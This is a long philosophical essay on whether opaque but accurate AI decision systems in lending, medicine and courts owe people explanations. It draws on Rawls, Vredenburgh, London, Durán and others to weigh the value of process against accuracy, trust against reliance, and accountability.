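# Process and outcome in AI decisions: explanation, trust and accountability

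## The question and the terms it uses

Banks, hospitals, employers, courts and government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, or to advise the officials who make them. Many of these systems learn from data instead of following written rules, and it can be hard or impossible to find out why they gave a particular answer. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much that matters. Some think an accurate system needs no explanation. Others think people have a claim to know how an institution reached a decision about them, even when the decision is right. People worried about unexplained decisions before computers existed. In Kafka's *The Trial*, officials arrest Josef K. and later execute him without ever telling him the charge. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses the novel in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) to argue that a bureaucracy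 can be opaque in much the same way as an algorithm.

### Two lenders

Suppose a woman applies for a £10,000 loan and the lender turns her down. The lender could be either of two firms. The open lender has a rule, published on its website, that it doesn't lend to anyone with less than three years of borrowing history, and she has fourteen months. The opaque lender feeds several hundred facts about her into a neural network, a kind of model that learns from examples by adjusting very many internal weights, and the network returns a score below the cut-off. Nobody at the firm can tell her which facts lowered her score. Suppose too that she would have defaulted, so either refusal would be correct, and that the two firms make mistakes equally often, both overall and for applicants like her.

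At the opaque lender, she cannot check whether the firm had her income wrong, does not know what to change before she applies again, and cannot tell whether her sex or postcode counted against her. These are real losses, but each is the loss of something useful, and we can remove them by adding details to the case. Suppose the data are right, an auditor has shown that the network does not discriminate, and she never plans to borrow again. If she still lacks something she was due, then knowing the process matters apart from its uses. Otherwise, it matters only for its uses, and anything that served them equally well could replace it.

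Most real applicants are in the earlier version of the case, where the data might be wrong and they will need credit again. That is a reason to care about explanations in practice, whatever the answer to the more abstract question.

### Who decides, and what makes a decision good

A decision-subject is a person a decision is about, such as the loan applicant, a patient or a defendant. The decision-maker is the person or institution with authority over the decision, here the lender. Behrends, Basl and Grant use both terms in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, where they argue that decision-makers owe decision-subjects duties of consideration. An AI adviser is a system whose output a human decision-maker or user may follow or reject. If a loan officer at the opaque lender sees the score and can overrule it, the network is an AI adviser. If the score goes straight into a refusal letter, the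 network is not an adviser, but the lender is still the decision-maker because it chose to hand the work to the network.

As Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, high-risk systems seldom act on people directly, because a human usually makes the final decision. This arrangement affects how good the decisions are, as well as who is blamed for them. A network that is right nine times in ten does not guarantee equally accurate decisions, since the loan officer may overrule it when it is right.

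The outcome is the decision itself, judged by whether it is correct or good for those it affects. The process is how the decision-maker reached it, including the data, rules and reasoning used and any hearing or checks. Lawyers divide fairness in a similar way. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR*, a guide to the European Union's data protection law and its AI Act, lists accuracy, reliability and non-discrimination under substantive fairness. It lists transparency, due process, consistency, human oversight and the right to an explanation under procedural fairness.

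Reliability doesn't fit neatly into that scheme, because it is a property of the process but we measure it by counting outcomes. It is the share of cases of a given kind in which a process gives the right result. A single decision can be correct even if the process behind it is unreliable. A lender that decided by tossing a coin would have had an even chance of refusing our applicant, and that refusal would have been as correct as the network's. A careful and highly reliable lender will still sometimes refuse people who would have repaid.

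The words "of a given kind" matter because a model can be much more reliable for some groups than for others. Imagine that 1,000 people apply to a lender, 900 with long borrowing histories and 100 with short ones. The lender's model is right for 855 of the first group and 55 of the second. It is right 91% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time for people with short histories, such as an applicant with fourteen months of borrowing. That is little better than a coin toss. Lenders also have trouble measuring reliability, because they learn whether the people they accepted repaid but seldom learn whether the people they refused would have.

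Some philosophers define "reliable" more strictly. Juan Durán, whose view Buijsman discusses, counts an algorithm as reliable only if its makers specified, coded and maintained it using formal methods, performance metrics and expert knowledge. A model that scored criminality from photographs of faces might pass an accuracy test and still fail Durán's standard, because expert knowledge does not support the idea that facial structure indicates criminality. More commonly, "reliable" refers only to the success rate, and this is the relevant meaning when people say that accuracy is all that counts.

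### Why a system can be opaque

A system is opaque when the people concerned cannot know why it gave one output rather than another. According to Buijsman, this can apply to a single case or to the system's behaviour in general. An engineer can print out every multiplication inside a neural network, but there are too many to survey, and no single one stands for anything a person would recognise, such as income or debt. This makes mistakes hard to foresee, so developers generally find them through extensive testing. Tesla's driving software, for example, once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and cars slowed down in the middle of the highway.

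Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity that people had often conflated in earlier debate, and the blog post *What's happening inside black box* (2016) labels them intentional, illiterate and intrinsic. The distinction is useful because the three sources need different remedies.

Intentional opacity is secrecy. If the open lender took its rule off the website, its applicants would know as little as the opaque lender's do, even though the rule fits on one line. An order to publish the rule would solve the problem. Illiterate opacity is a lack of technical knowledge. If the lender hands over its code and the applicant cannot read code, she needs an expert to read it for her. Intrinsic opacity remains even when the code is disclosed and experts examine it. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) describes systems whose decision procedures are unavailable even to their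 designers, because the procedures emerge from the interaction between the code and complex training data. A firm could publish every weight of such a network, and its own engineers still could not tell the applicant why she fell below the line.

In practice, a model can be opaque because it is both secret and complex. Washington, D.C. used a model called IMPACT to score its schoolteachers and help decide whom to dismiss. Vredenburgh describes the model as complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain the dismissals. After colleagues lost their jobs, Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. It made little difference to her whether the contractor was unwilling or unable to explain the model. While a company keeps its model secret, outsiders also cannot find out whether the company itself understands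 it.

### What an explanation explains

Someone who asks "why did you refuse me?" may want any of three kinds of explanation that Vredenburgh distinguishes. A causal explanation names what brought an event about. In Vredenburgh's example, Aruna fails to collect her friend Myisha from the airport because Aruna is ill, and the illness is a causal explanation. An intentional explanation gives the reasons a person acted on. Aruna's illness is not an intentional explanation, because she did not weigh it and then act on it. If she had stayed at home to finish a film, her wish to see the ending would have been one. A normative explanation gives the reasons that actually count in favour of an action. These may differ from the reasons the person had in mind, and there may be none in favour of staying at home to finish the film.

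The causal explanation of the open lender's refusal is that the applicant had fourteen months of history rather than thirty-six. By Taylor's test, a factor made a difference if the event would not have happened without it. The intentional explanation is that the managers adopted the rule to reduce defaults. The normative explanation would have to show that short histories do predict default and that it is fair to turn people away on that ground. The website gives only the causal explanation, so the lender is less open than it seemed. In Taylor's example of a refused mortgage, an applicant who learns that a lack of loan history made the difference may still wonder whether the lender uses it as a sign of responsible borrowing, or whether it matters only because it goes along with being well off. The second basis is arguably less fair and could entrench existing inequality.

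Each kind of explanation poses a different difficulty for the opaque lender. A causal explanation may be unavailable, or the firm may offer a plausible but false substitute. An explanation is faithful when it identifies what actually produced the output, and it takes experiments to find out whether current explanation methods do this. As for intentional explanations, Taylor doubts that it makes sense to ask an automated system for its reasons, and compares this to asking a cloud why it rained. The managers who bought the network had reasons, but they may decline to give them. A normative explanation, or justification, is in one way easier to provide, because it states what makes a decision right or permissible whether or not that helped cause the decision. This also makes it easy to abuse, since a firm can give a respectable justification for a refusal that actually came from a typing error.

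Explanations also differ in scope. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), distinguish an account of how a system works in general from an account of one specific decision. Only the general account can exist before the decision is made. For the open lender the two accounts are nearly the same, because anyone who has the rule and the applicant's file can work out the refusal. For a neural network, someone can have a general account without being able to explain a specific decision. Vredenburgh draws here on the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who distinguishes knowing the high-level rules that link a system's inputs to its outputs, knowing how the code carries out those rules, and knowing how a particular run produced its result. Engineers can sometimes build a simpler model with explicit rules and check that its outputs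 match the network's on new cases. They then know roughly what the network does, but they still can't retrace any single run.

Neither scope covers everything an applicant might want to know. From "You would have got the loan with another £4,000 of income", she learns what to do next, but not whether the lender asked the same of other people. As Taylor notes, judging fairness requires knowing how the criteria apply across a population. But even a perfect description of the lender's general policy would not show her that a clerk left a digit out of her salary. Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to supply mainly the general account. Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation* (2025), argue that in most cases people have no right to either.

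### Trust, reliance and accountability

People rely on something when they act on it because they expect it to be right. Trust is reliance plus something else, and philosophers disagree about what that is. The most influential proposal comes from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which argues that people who trust someone depend on that person's good will towards them, and so accept that the person could harm them. This makes betrayal possible, whereas mere reliance leads at worst to disappointment. Baier gives the example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on his good will. Reliance can also outlast trust. Customers who learn that somebody has poisoned food in the local shop may have to keep buying there,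 relying on the new security guards to deter poisoners.

Good will may not be quite what defines trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports the objections that we seem to trust strangers without supposing that they wish us well, and that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. One reply is that we trust strangers to be decent because we believe they are committed to decency. A definition that allows either good will or commitment keeps the useful part of Baier's account, which is that failure can count as betrayal.

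By that standard, the applicant and the loan officer can trust or distrust the lender, but they can only rely on a credit-scoring network, which they can no more sensibly trust than an alarm clock. Much of the experimental work on "trust in AI" counts how often people follow a system's advice, which is reliance. It should be judged against the standard of appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trust is also in tension with checking because, according to the encyclopedia, beyond some point the more one monitors people, the less one trusts them. An applicant who wants the reasons for her refusal so that she can verify them is partly asking for a way to do without trust.

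Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which argues that transparency alone is not enough, because information can be public without any particular body examining it. The open lender may therefore be transparent but unaccountable, if it publishes its rule and nobody has the standing to question it. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi add in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that an agent accountable only to itself is not accountable. The applicant can enter this relation through contestation, which means challenging the decision so that somebody will review or reverse it.

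The puzzle about the two lenders raises three questions. Does a good process have value of its own, as some theories of procedural value hold, or only through the results it tends to produce? Are decision-subjects entitled to know the process? And should people trust, or at least rely on, advice when they cannot learn how the adviser reached it? An answer to one does not settle the others. Someone who values process only for its results can still hold that applicants are entitled to an explanation, because they need it to catch mistakes. And a doctor may be right to follow a system that reads scans better than any colleague, even though the patient can fairly complain that nobody can explain how it reached its result.

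## Whether a good process adds value to a good result

The value a process can add depends partly on whether there is a right result to find. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published 1971), Rawls classifies procedures by whether there is a standard for the right result that doesn't depend on the procedure and, if there is, whether we can devise a procedure that is sure to meet it.

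### Cakes, trials and bets

Suppose several people want to share a cake equally. One of them cuts it and takes the last piece. The others will leave the smallest slice, so the cutter does best by making all the slices the same size. People know the standard (equal shares) in advance, and the procedure guarantees that it is met, provided the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as possible. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice and thinks it is rare in cases that matter.

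A criminal trial is his example of imperfect procedural justice. The court should convict a defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of rules will achieve that every time. An innocent man may go to prison even though everyone in the courtroom did their job properly.

In pure procedural justice, there is no standard for a fair result apart from the procedure itself. If friends freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever each has at the end is fair. Rawls adds that the bets must actually be made. Almost any distribution of money could have come about through fair bets, so a thief with £500 in his pocket can't defend himself by saying that he might have won it.

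Diagnosis is a clear example of imperfect procedural justice, since the patient has a tumour or doesn't, whatever the scan shows. Credit scoring is mostly the same, because the applicant will either repay or default. Buijsman reads the case for accurate but unexplained AI as an appeal to this kind of justice, although people who defend such AI don't put it that way. But a lender must also choose a cut-off, and nothing about an applicant with a 12% chance of default settles whether it should be 10% or 15%. People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about that policy.

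Organ allocation is more mixed. How long each patient would live with a new kidney is a factual question, and a model's prediction can be wrong. Whether to favour the sickest patient or the one who would gain the most years is a different sort of question. Rawls uses the term allocative justice for dividing a fixed stock of goods among people who did not produce them and have no prior claim to them, which roughly fits donated kidneys. He thinks it natural to divide such goods by need, or to maximise total satisfaction "unless equality is preferred", and these criteria can lead to different choices of patient. If two patients are level on every criterion, the hospital might draw lots. This is a fair gamble, and no model could replace it by predicting the rightful winner, because there is no rightful winner before the draw.

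Solum (2004), in *Procedural Justice*, points out that a compass and some geometry would divide a cake more equally than the usual rule. Perhaps we like the rule because it is nearly as accurate and much less trouble. Or perhaps a cutter who gets a small slice has no complaint because she made the cut herself. In that case, some of the fairness would come from her part in the process rather than the size of her slice.

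### The coin and the oracle

One way to look for value in a process is to hold the result fixed. In a hypothetical case, a judge hears no evidence and convicts a defendant of burglary on a coin toss. The defendant did commit the burglary, so the verdict is correct, and the sentence is the usual one. Yet almost anyone would say that something has gone badly wrong.

But this judge is also unreliable, and that may be all that bothers us. Suppose 80 out of every 100 defendants are guilty. The coin convicts about 40 of the guilty and 10 of the innocent. That means 80% of the people it convicts are guilty, the same share as among all defendants, so a conviction is no evidence of guilt. A court that judged 95% of the guilty and 95% of the innocent correctly would convict 76 guilty people and one innocent one, so a conviction would raise the probability of guilt from 80% to nearly 99%.

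So we should hold reliability fixed too. We can do this by comparing an imaginary oracle that always gives the correct verdict, without hearing anyone or giving reasons, with an equally infallible court that listens to defendants first. Anyone who prefers the court must have a reason other than accuracy.

*Procedural Justice and Relational Theory* (Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott, 2021) cites an English judge who remarked in 1723 that even God did not condemn Adam before calling him to answer for himself. God presumably knew the facts already, so the hearing was not needed to establish them. In a chapter of the same book, Emanuela Ceva argues that even if juries were omniscient, people could still demand to take an active part in their trials. Ceva is answering the philosopher Richard Arneson, who thinks there would be no case for rights such as the right to a lawyer or a jury if scrapping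 them made verdicts fairer without serious harm elsewhere.

I would not put much weight on a bare intuition about the oracle. Our intuitions come from courts that make mistakes, where silencing the defendant is dangerous, and we may carry that suspicion over to a case where the danger is ruled out. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, a leading defender of the value of process, makes a similar concession in a passage that Solum quotes. He says the feeling that process matters might be a delusion, because we are so used to presenting our wish for a better result as a complaint about fairness.

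### Good espresso from a bad machine

Epistemologists have a similar puzzle, called the swamping problem. Some hold that knowledge is, roughly, true belief that comes from a reliable process. Most people also think that knowledge is better than a lucky true belief. Linda Zagzebski argued that reliability can't explain why. If a reliable espresso machine and a bad one that happened to work this time make equally good cups, the first cup is no better than the second. We want reliable machines because they tend to make good espresso, but once a cup is good, its source adds no further value. By the same reasoning, a correct refusal of a loan is no better for coming from a reliable lender.

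Ceva reports a similar kitchen example from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A cook assures her guests that the pasta must be good because she made it in the best machine on the market, but the guests would rather taste it. Nussbaum uses the example to show that a good procedure doesn't guarantee a good result, whereas Zagzebski's argument starts from a result we already know is good. The difference matters for decisions about people, because we often can't check whether they were right. A judge can't look up the true answer after the trial, and a lender can't see whether the people it refused would have repaid. Until we know whether the result is right, the reliability of the process is some of the best evidence we have about it.

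Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson replied to the puzzle in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge* (2009). If today's good espresso came from a reliable machine, tomorrow's will probably be good as well. Put in terms of belief, they claim that

More true beliefs of the same kind are more likely if we know that a true belief came from a reliable process than if we know only that it is true.

The inequality holds only if the same sort of question comes up again, the person still has the method and keeps using it, and the method stays reliable. If the machine makes one perfect cup and then breaks, there is no extra value.

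Applied to decisions, Zagzebski's argument implies that reliability cannot improve a decision we already know to be correct. If the process matters to that decision, it must be for some other reason. On Goldman and Olsson's reply, a lender with ten thousand more applications to judge has good reason to care whether its last success was luck. But this benefits the later applicants, not a woman whom the lender has correctly refused and who will never borrow again. The reply also gives no reason to prefer a court that hears people to the oracle, since the oracle's future verdicts will be just as accurate.

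### What the oracle leaves standing

So far I have not distinguished between several ways a process could matter. It could be evidence that the result is right, or it could lead to better results later. It could also be part of what makes the result fair, as with the bets, or show respect for the person the decision is about. The oracle affects each of these differently.

If everyone knows that the oracle is infallible, nobody needs a public hearing as evidence that its verdicts are right. But before anyone could know that, somebody would have to check many of its verdicts against facts established in some other way, which would take the kind of investigation that the oracle is supposed to replace.

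Process can still improve later results when an oracle is always right, though not by correcting mistakes. Solum argues that the real work of legal procedure is to guide what people do after the judgment. A court tells the parties what it found and how a vague rule applies to them. Suppose the oracle convicts a shopkeeper of selling an unsafe toy. If it prints only "guilty", she doesn't know which toys to take off the shelf. This is a good reason for an institution to publish its rules and findings, but not a reason to hear anyone, because the oracle could print that information without a hearing.

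Even with the oracle, a process can still create fairness of its own, but only where there is not yet a right answer for the oracle to give. The oracle can correctly identify who committed a burglary, but when a hospital plans a draw between two equally placed patients for a kidney, there is no right answer about who should win before the hospital holds the draw.

Respect is the remaining reason a good process might add value to a good result. If ignoring a defendant wrongs her, then using the oracle to decide her case wrongs her, however accurate it is. The main theories of procedure disagree about whether ignoring her is a wrong.

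### Procedures as instruments

Instrumentalists think procedures matter only for their results. The lawyer and economist Richard Posner defends a version in which a legal system should minimise the sum of the cost of its mistakes and the cost of running it. On his view, a safeguard that costs a dollar and prevents 99 cents' worth of error is a waste. The US Supreme Court reasoned in much this way in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), when it considered whether officials could stop someone's social security benefits after reading written submissions, without an oral hearing. The court weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the likely value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government, and decided that written submissions were enough.

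Denise Meyerson objects that this doesn't take legal rights seriously. If the law entitles a woman to a benefit, she should get it even when society would gain by keeping the money. It is odd for the state to grant her that right and then let cost alone decide whether she gets the procedures she needs to enforce it.

Ronald Dworkin tried to meet this objection while still judging procedures by their results. An innocent prisoner and a guilty one both lose their liberty, but the innocent one also suffers an injustice, which Dworkin calls moral harm. Moral harm counts for more than an ordinary loss. A society still needn't spend everything it has on accurate trials, since people accept some risk of injustice for quite modest gains in the rest of their lives. Dworkin therefore argues for two limited rights. Legislators must give the risk of moral harm its proper weight, so they couldn't reject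 a rule that made trials more accurate at no cost. Once they have set a level of protection, they must also apply it consistently. For example, Dworkin thought it unfair for the United States to try terrorism suspects before military tribunals with fewer safeguards than ordinary courts. He finds it hard to see what moral harm there could be apart from the harm of a mistaken decision, and if there is none, the oracle wrongs nobody.

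Dworkin's two rights secure little. A court that got a third of its cases wrong could expose everyone to that risk equally. As Meyerson argues, drawing on the legal scholar Robert Bone, Dworkin has replaced a right to accurate results with a right to a fair share of the risk of error. An innocent person convicted by such a court might have no complaint about the procedure, which is hard to reconcile with Dworkin's insistence that society should honour people's rights even when doing so is expensive. Rawls may do better, because he expects a trial to reach the right result "at least most of the time", which one can read as a minimum standard of accuracy.

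Meyerson goes on to argue that protecting rights can't be the only point of just procedures, because they protect rights so imperfectly. I don't think this follows. Something can have only one purpose and serve it badly, as a leaky umbrella does. The argument also doesn't apply to the oracle, which protects rights perfectly. To show that the oracle wrongs people, we need a direct argument that ignoring them is wrong.

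The differences between these theories would affect which AI systems a court could use. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) works through several of them. A follower of Posner could accept an opaque model that makes mistakes if it saved judges enough time. A follower of Dworkin would object to those mistakes, and would also refuse to replace a complex model with a simpler, more explainable one if that made wrong verdicts substantially more likely.

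### Being heard and being an equal

The best-known direct argument that a good process adds value is Mashaw's dignitary theory. Mashaw observes that people distinguish losing from being treated unfairly, and that they tend to describe unfair treatment by saying that officials did not take them "seriously as persons". Jeremy Waldron, who holds a similar view, says that deciding what to do about a suspect isn't like deciding what to do about a rabid dog or a dilapidated house. The suspect has her own account of what she did and why, and a court that never asks for it treats her as a thing to dispose of.

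Ceva supports a version of this with a case from the film *The Accused*. Three men rape a woman called Sarah. The lawyers agree a plea to assault, so she never tells her story to a jury. She is furious, although the men go to prison for about as long as they would have for rape. Ceva accepts that some of this is about the result, since the record names the wrong crime. The case therefore doesn't quite hold the result fixed. But Ceva thinks Sarah was also wronged because other people negotiated over her case as if she had no part in it.

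An older thought experiment by Joel Feinberg isolates the point better. He imagined a place called Nowhereville, where people give each other everything that justice requires, but nobody has any rights, so nobody can claim what they are due. Similarly, a defendant before the oracle gets the right verdict but has no standing to demand it or to make anyone answer her.

The most serious objection to the dignitary view is that dignity may matter less than accuracy. Solum accepts that hearing people respects them, but compares the value of dignity alone to that of good manners and doubts that it can outweigh the rights that accurate verdicts protect. Suppose 1,000 innocent people come to trial. A very good court hears them all and convicts ten by mistake, while the oracle convicts none. Anyone who prefers the court would have to tell the ten prisoners that giving everyone a hearing justified their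 sentences, and I doubt many people would say that. This doesn't show that a hearing is worthless, though, and even a small value is enough to decide between two equally accurate procedures.

It is also unclear what a hearing before the oracle would achieve, since much of the point of speaking to a judge is that you might change the judge's mind, and an oracle has nothing to learn. Solum notes that no amount of participation can redeem a sham trial, and a hearing that cannot affect the verdict comes close to one. A defender of the dignitary view could reply that the defendant might still explain herself, or ask the state to justify the law it is applying. That seems right to me, but then the value of a hearing depends on somebody being there to respond.

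Human judges give reasons that litigants can contest, and nobody checks whether those reasons caused the verdict. For courts that use AI, Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that someone who holds the dignitary view could settle for a plausible approximation of how a model works, as long as the judge's reasons for relying on it gave the litigant something to contest. Critics call this kind of approach procedural fetishism. The litigant might end up arguing about reasons that had nothing to do with the output, and the argument could make a discriminatory system look legitimate.

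Meyerson and Mackenzie think the dignitary account of respect concentrates too much on people as rational agents and too little on their standing among other people. Their relational view, set out in *Procedural justice and the law* (2018), draws on findings in social psychology that people judge a procedure largely by how the authorities treat them. People look for respect, neutrality, trustworthy motives and a chance to speak, and they take these as signs of whether they count as full members of the group. Mackenzie argues that they are right to care about how they are treated. In a society of equals, an official who demeans a benefit claimant wrongs her even if he pays her the correct amount.

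Ceva objects to any view that locates the value of a process in what it communicates and how that affects people's self-esteem, because messages depend on who receives them. The same treatment may humiliate one person and barely bother another, and people can get used to bad treatment. Would the plea bargain have been just if Sarah had been too timid to be angry? Mackenzie's chapter suggests an answer, citing Christian Schemmel's point that what an institution expresses depends partly on how the people it deals with may reasonably understand its actions, and not only on what its officials meant. A test of reasonable understanding needn't vary with how hurt Sarah felt.

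But what is reasonable depends on the circumstances. If the oracle judges ministers and cleaners alike, and everyone knows it is infallible, nobody need take its silence as a sign that they rank below others. Its silence would suggest this if rich defendants could buy a hearing while everyone else went to the oracle. So I think the relational view gives us a reason to look at who has to use the oracle, but not to reject the oracle as such. A bank that offered its wealthy clients a meeting with a manager and sent everyone else an unexplained score would be open to the same complaint, even if the score were more accurate than the manager.

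### Counting the process as part of the result

Instrumentalists have one more reply. Critics say that if only results matter, a court should torture defendants whenever torture would make its verdicts more accurate. Arneson answers that running a procedure has consequences too, and the pain of torture is one of them. Solum widens the idea of an outcome in a similar way. A plaintiff who wins exactly the damages she is owed, and pays more than that in legal fees, has not had a good outcome. Solum also writes out the sum that a utilitarian would do for each possible procedure *i*:

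U*ᵢ* = S*ᵢ* + A*ᵢ* + B*ᵢ* − C*ᵢ*

Here S is the satisfaction people get from taking part, A is the benefit of accuracy, B is any other benefit and C is the cost. If people like having a hearing, hearings raise S, so the instrumentalist can recommend them without admitting that process has any special value.

How much we concede here to defenders of process depends on what we count. If we count only feelings, then ignoring someone is bad only as far as it upsets her, and a convincing sham hearing would do as well as a real one. Most people who care about process would reject that. If instead we count ignoring her as bad even when she doesn't mind, we accept the defenders' claim that two procedures can differ in value even when they produce the same verdicts and equally contented defendants.

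The two sides would still disagree about trade-offs. If a hearing is one good to be weighed against others, enough extra accuracy or a large enough saving can outweigh it. Ceva denies that a gain in one dimension of justice can fully make up for a loss in another. On the instrumentalist's view, the lender with the opaque model may have a real reason to tell an applicant how it reached its decision, but still be right not to if the only model it could explain would reject many more people who would have repaid.

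## The argument that accuracy is enough

If a lender can explain its decisions only by using a model that wrongly refuses more people, those people pay for everyone else's explanations. In a hospital, the price may be a missed tumour. Several philosophers have therefore argued that an institution may use the most accurate system it can get, whether or not anyone can explain the results. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

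1. Wrong decisions harm people.
2. An opaque system would make fewer wrong decisions than an explainable one.
3. Explanations do not bring enough benefit to make up for the extra harm.
4. Therefore, the institution should use the opaque system.

You can accept this argument and still think explanations have some value, as long as you think avoiding the mistakes matters more. Anyone who thinks institutions owe people an explanation regardless of the results will reject step 3. But some objections appeal only to results.

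### Medicine that works before anyone knows why

The bioethicist Alex John London published a well-known version of the argument in 2019. We tend to expect experts to explain their advice, and in some fields they can. A structural engineer knows enough about loads and materials to explain why a bridge will stand. Medical knowledge is much patchier. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors had good reason to prescribe these drugs anyway, because patients who took them got better.

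A convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials proved them wrong. London worries that people who insist on explainable models will repeat this mistake, preferring a method that makes sense to one that works. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless something makes up for the lost accuracy. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) argues that a preference for accuracy over interpretability may also be a lethal prejudice.

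London does not think a high test score is enough to show that a system is reliable. In London's view, developers should test the system on data from several settings, compare it with standard care in trials that measure results patients care about, and keep checking it once it is in use. Doctors should use it only for the tasks for which it has passed these tests.

The comparison with aspirin, though, treats two kinds of ignorance as one. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it acts on the brain, but she can explain that she chose it because the patient has bipolar disorder and lithium has helped such patients before. With an opaque system, nobody can explain the choice itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes this distinction between understanding how a model works and understanding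 how the world works. London could reply that a trial can show that a system works, just as it can for a drug. That gives the doctor a reason to follow the system, but the patient still doesn't learn which facts about her led to the recommendation, and neither does a colleague who suspects that one of those facts is wrong.

### Reliability without explanation

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, begin with what doctors are entitled to believe. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates doses of chemotherapy. On their theory, computational reliabilism, medical staff can justifiably believe that a dose is right because a reliable system produced it, even if no human could follow the calculation. They put this as a comparison of probabilities, much like Goldman and Olsson's reply to the espresso puzzle:

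P(next results are trustworthy | the system is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | an unreliable system got the earlier ones right by luck)

This is a low standard, since dose-AI could do better than a lucky guesser and still be dangerous. Four indicators provide most of the evidence that a system is reliable. Developers check its answers against known solutions and experimental data, test whether its results reflect real features of the problem or quirks of the model, look at its record of successes and failures, and ask experts to judge it. Reliability in this strict sense also depends on where the system is used. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that advised on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

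Durán and Jongsma argue that adding a second program to explain the first only moves the problem. If a heat map shows that a skin-cancer detector relied on the edge of a mole, the doctor has to trust that the heat map describes the detector correctly, and the program that drew it may be just as opaque. They accept that such tools can add to the evidence that a system is reliable, but not that they can replace the rest of that evidence. This is a good objection to explanations that developers add afterwards, but it doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read directly, since nobody needs a second program to understand the open lender's rule about three years of borrowing history.

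Durán and Jongsma also stop short of the four-step argument's conclusion. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. They can disagree in this way even if they all believe the warning. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result, and that doctors and patients must still deliberate about it.

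Maya Krishnan made a version of this argument in 2020 by asking what people want interpretability for. Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that it names one possible solution as if it were the problem. Buijsman sets out three aims that Krishnan considers. The first is to justify relying on an output, and Krishnan argues that a process provides this justification if it is reliable enough. Reliability here seems to mean just a high success rate, without Durán and Jongsma's four indicators. The second aim is to prevent discrimination. Auditors can detect it by comparing outcomes across groups, and developers can often correct it without understanding the model. The third is to reconcile a system's output with a person's own judgement when the two conflict, and Krishnan suggests that knowing which features the system considered is enough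 for this.

The point about discrimination holds up well for groups. An auditor who compares men and women with similar finances can discover that a lender treats women worse without looking inside its network. But a woman who wants to know whether her sex counted against her learns only how the lender treats women in general. The suggestion about conflicting judgements looks weaker, because in the experiments Buijsman cites, showing people which features mattered did little to improve their decisions.

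### Human decision-makers are opaque too

The alternative to an opaque system is often a person rather than a simpler model, and people may be no easier to understand. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three co-authors argue that we may be holding machines to an unrealistic standard because we overestimate how transparent humans are. A loan officer may decide in the first few seconds because an applicant is well dressed, and then sincerely cite the applicant's income as the reason. Judges have to give reasons, but those reasons can conceal motives the judges themselves are barely aware of. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

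Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces this argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if this is so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Zerilli and his co-authors support some form of right to an explanation, but they think machines should explain decisions as people do to each other, by giving reasons rather than describing their inner workings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means explaining what something does by treating it as an agent with beliefs and aims. A car insurer could tell a driver how heavily her night-time driving counted against her, and that she would have paid less if she had driven less at night. It wouldn't have to describe the network's layers, just as a judge explaining a ruling doesn't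 have to describe her neurons.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 with the case of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent a wrong reading of the plane's angle to its automatic stability system, which pushed the nose down. Anyone trying to prevent another crash needs to know that the design depended so heavily on one sensor. An explanation in terms of beliefs and aims, such as that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it, doesn't help them. Engineers can often inspect and change a machine's design in ways that are impossible with a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh think this makes us more responsible for what machines do, and so gives us a reason to demand more transparency from them.

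Their other objection is that some networks may not have reasons of the kind that Zerilli and his co-authors want. An image classifier can combine the colours of many pixels into a feature that matches no human concept. If that feature decides whether the network reports a dog, there may be no belief about dogs to cite. Another program might generate the explanation that the network detected four legs, but nobody could be sure it was true.

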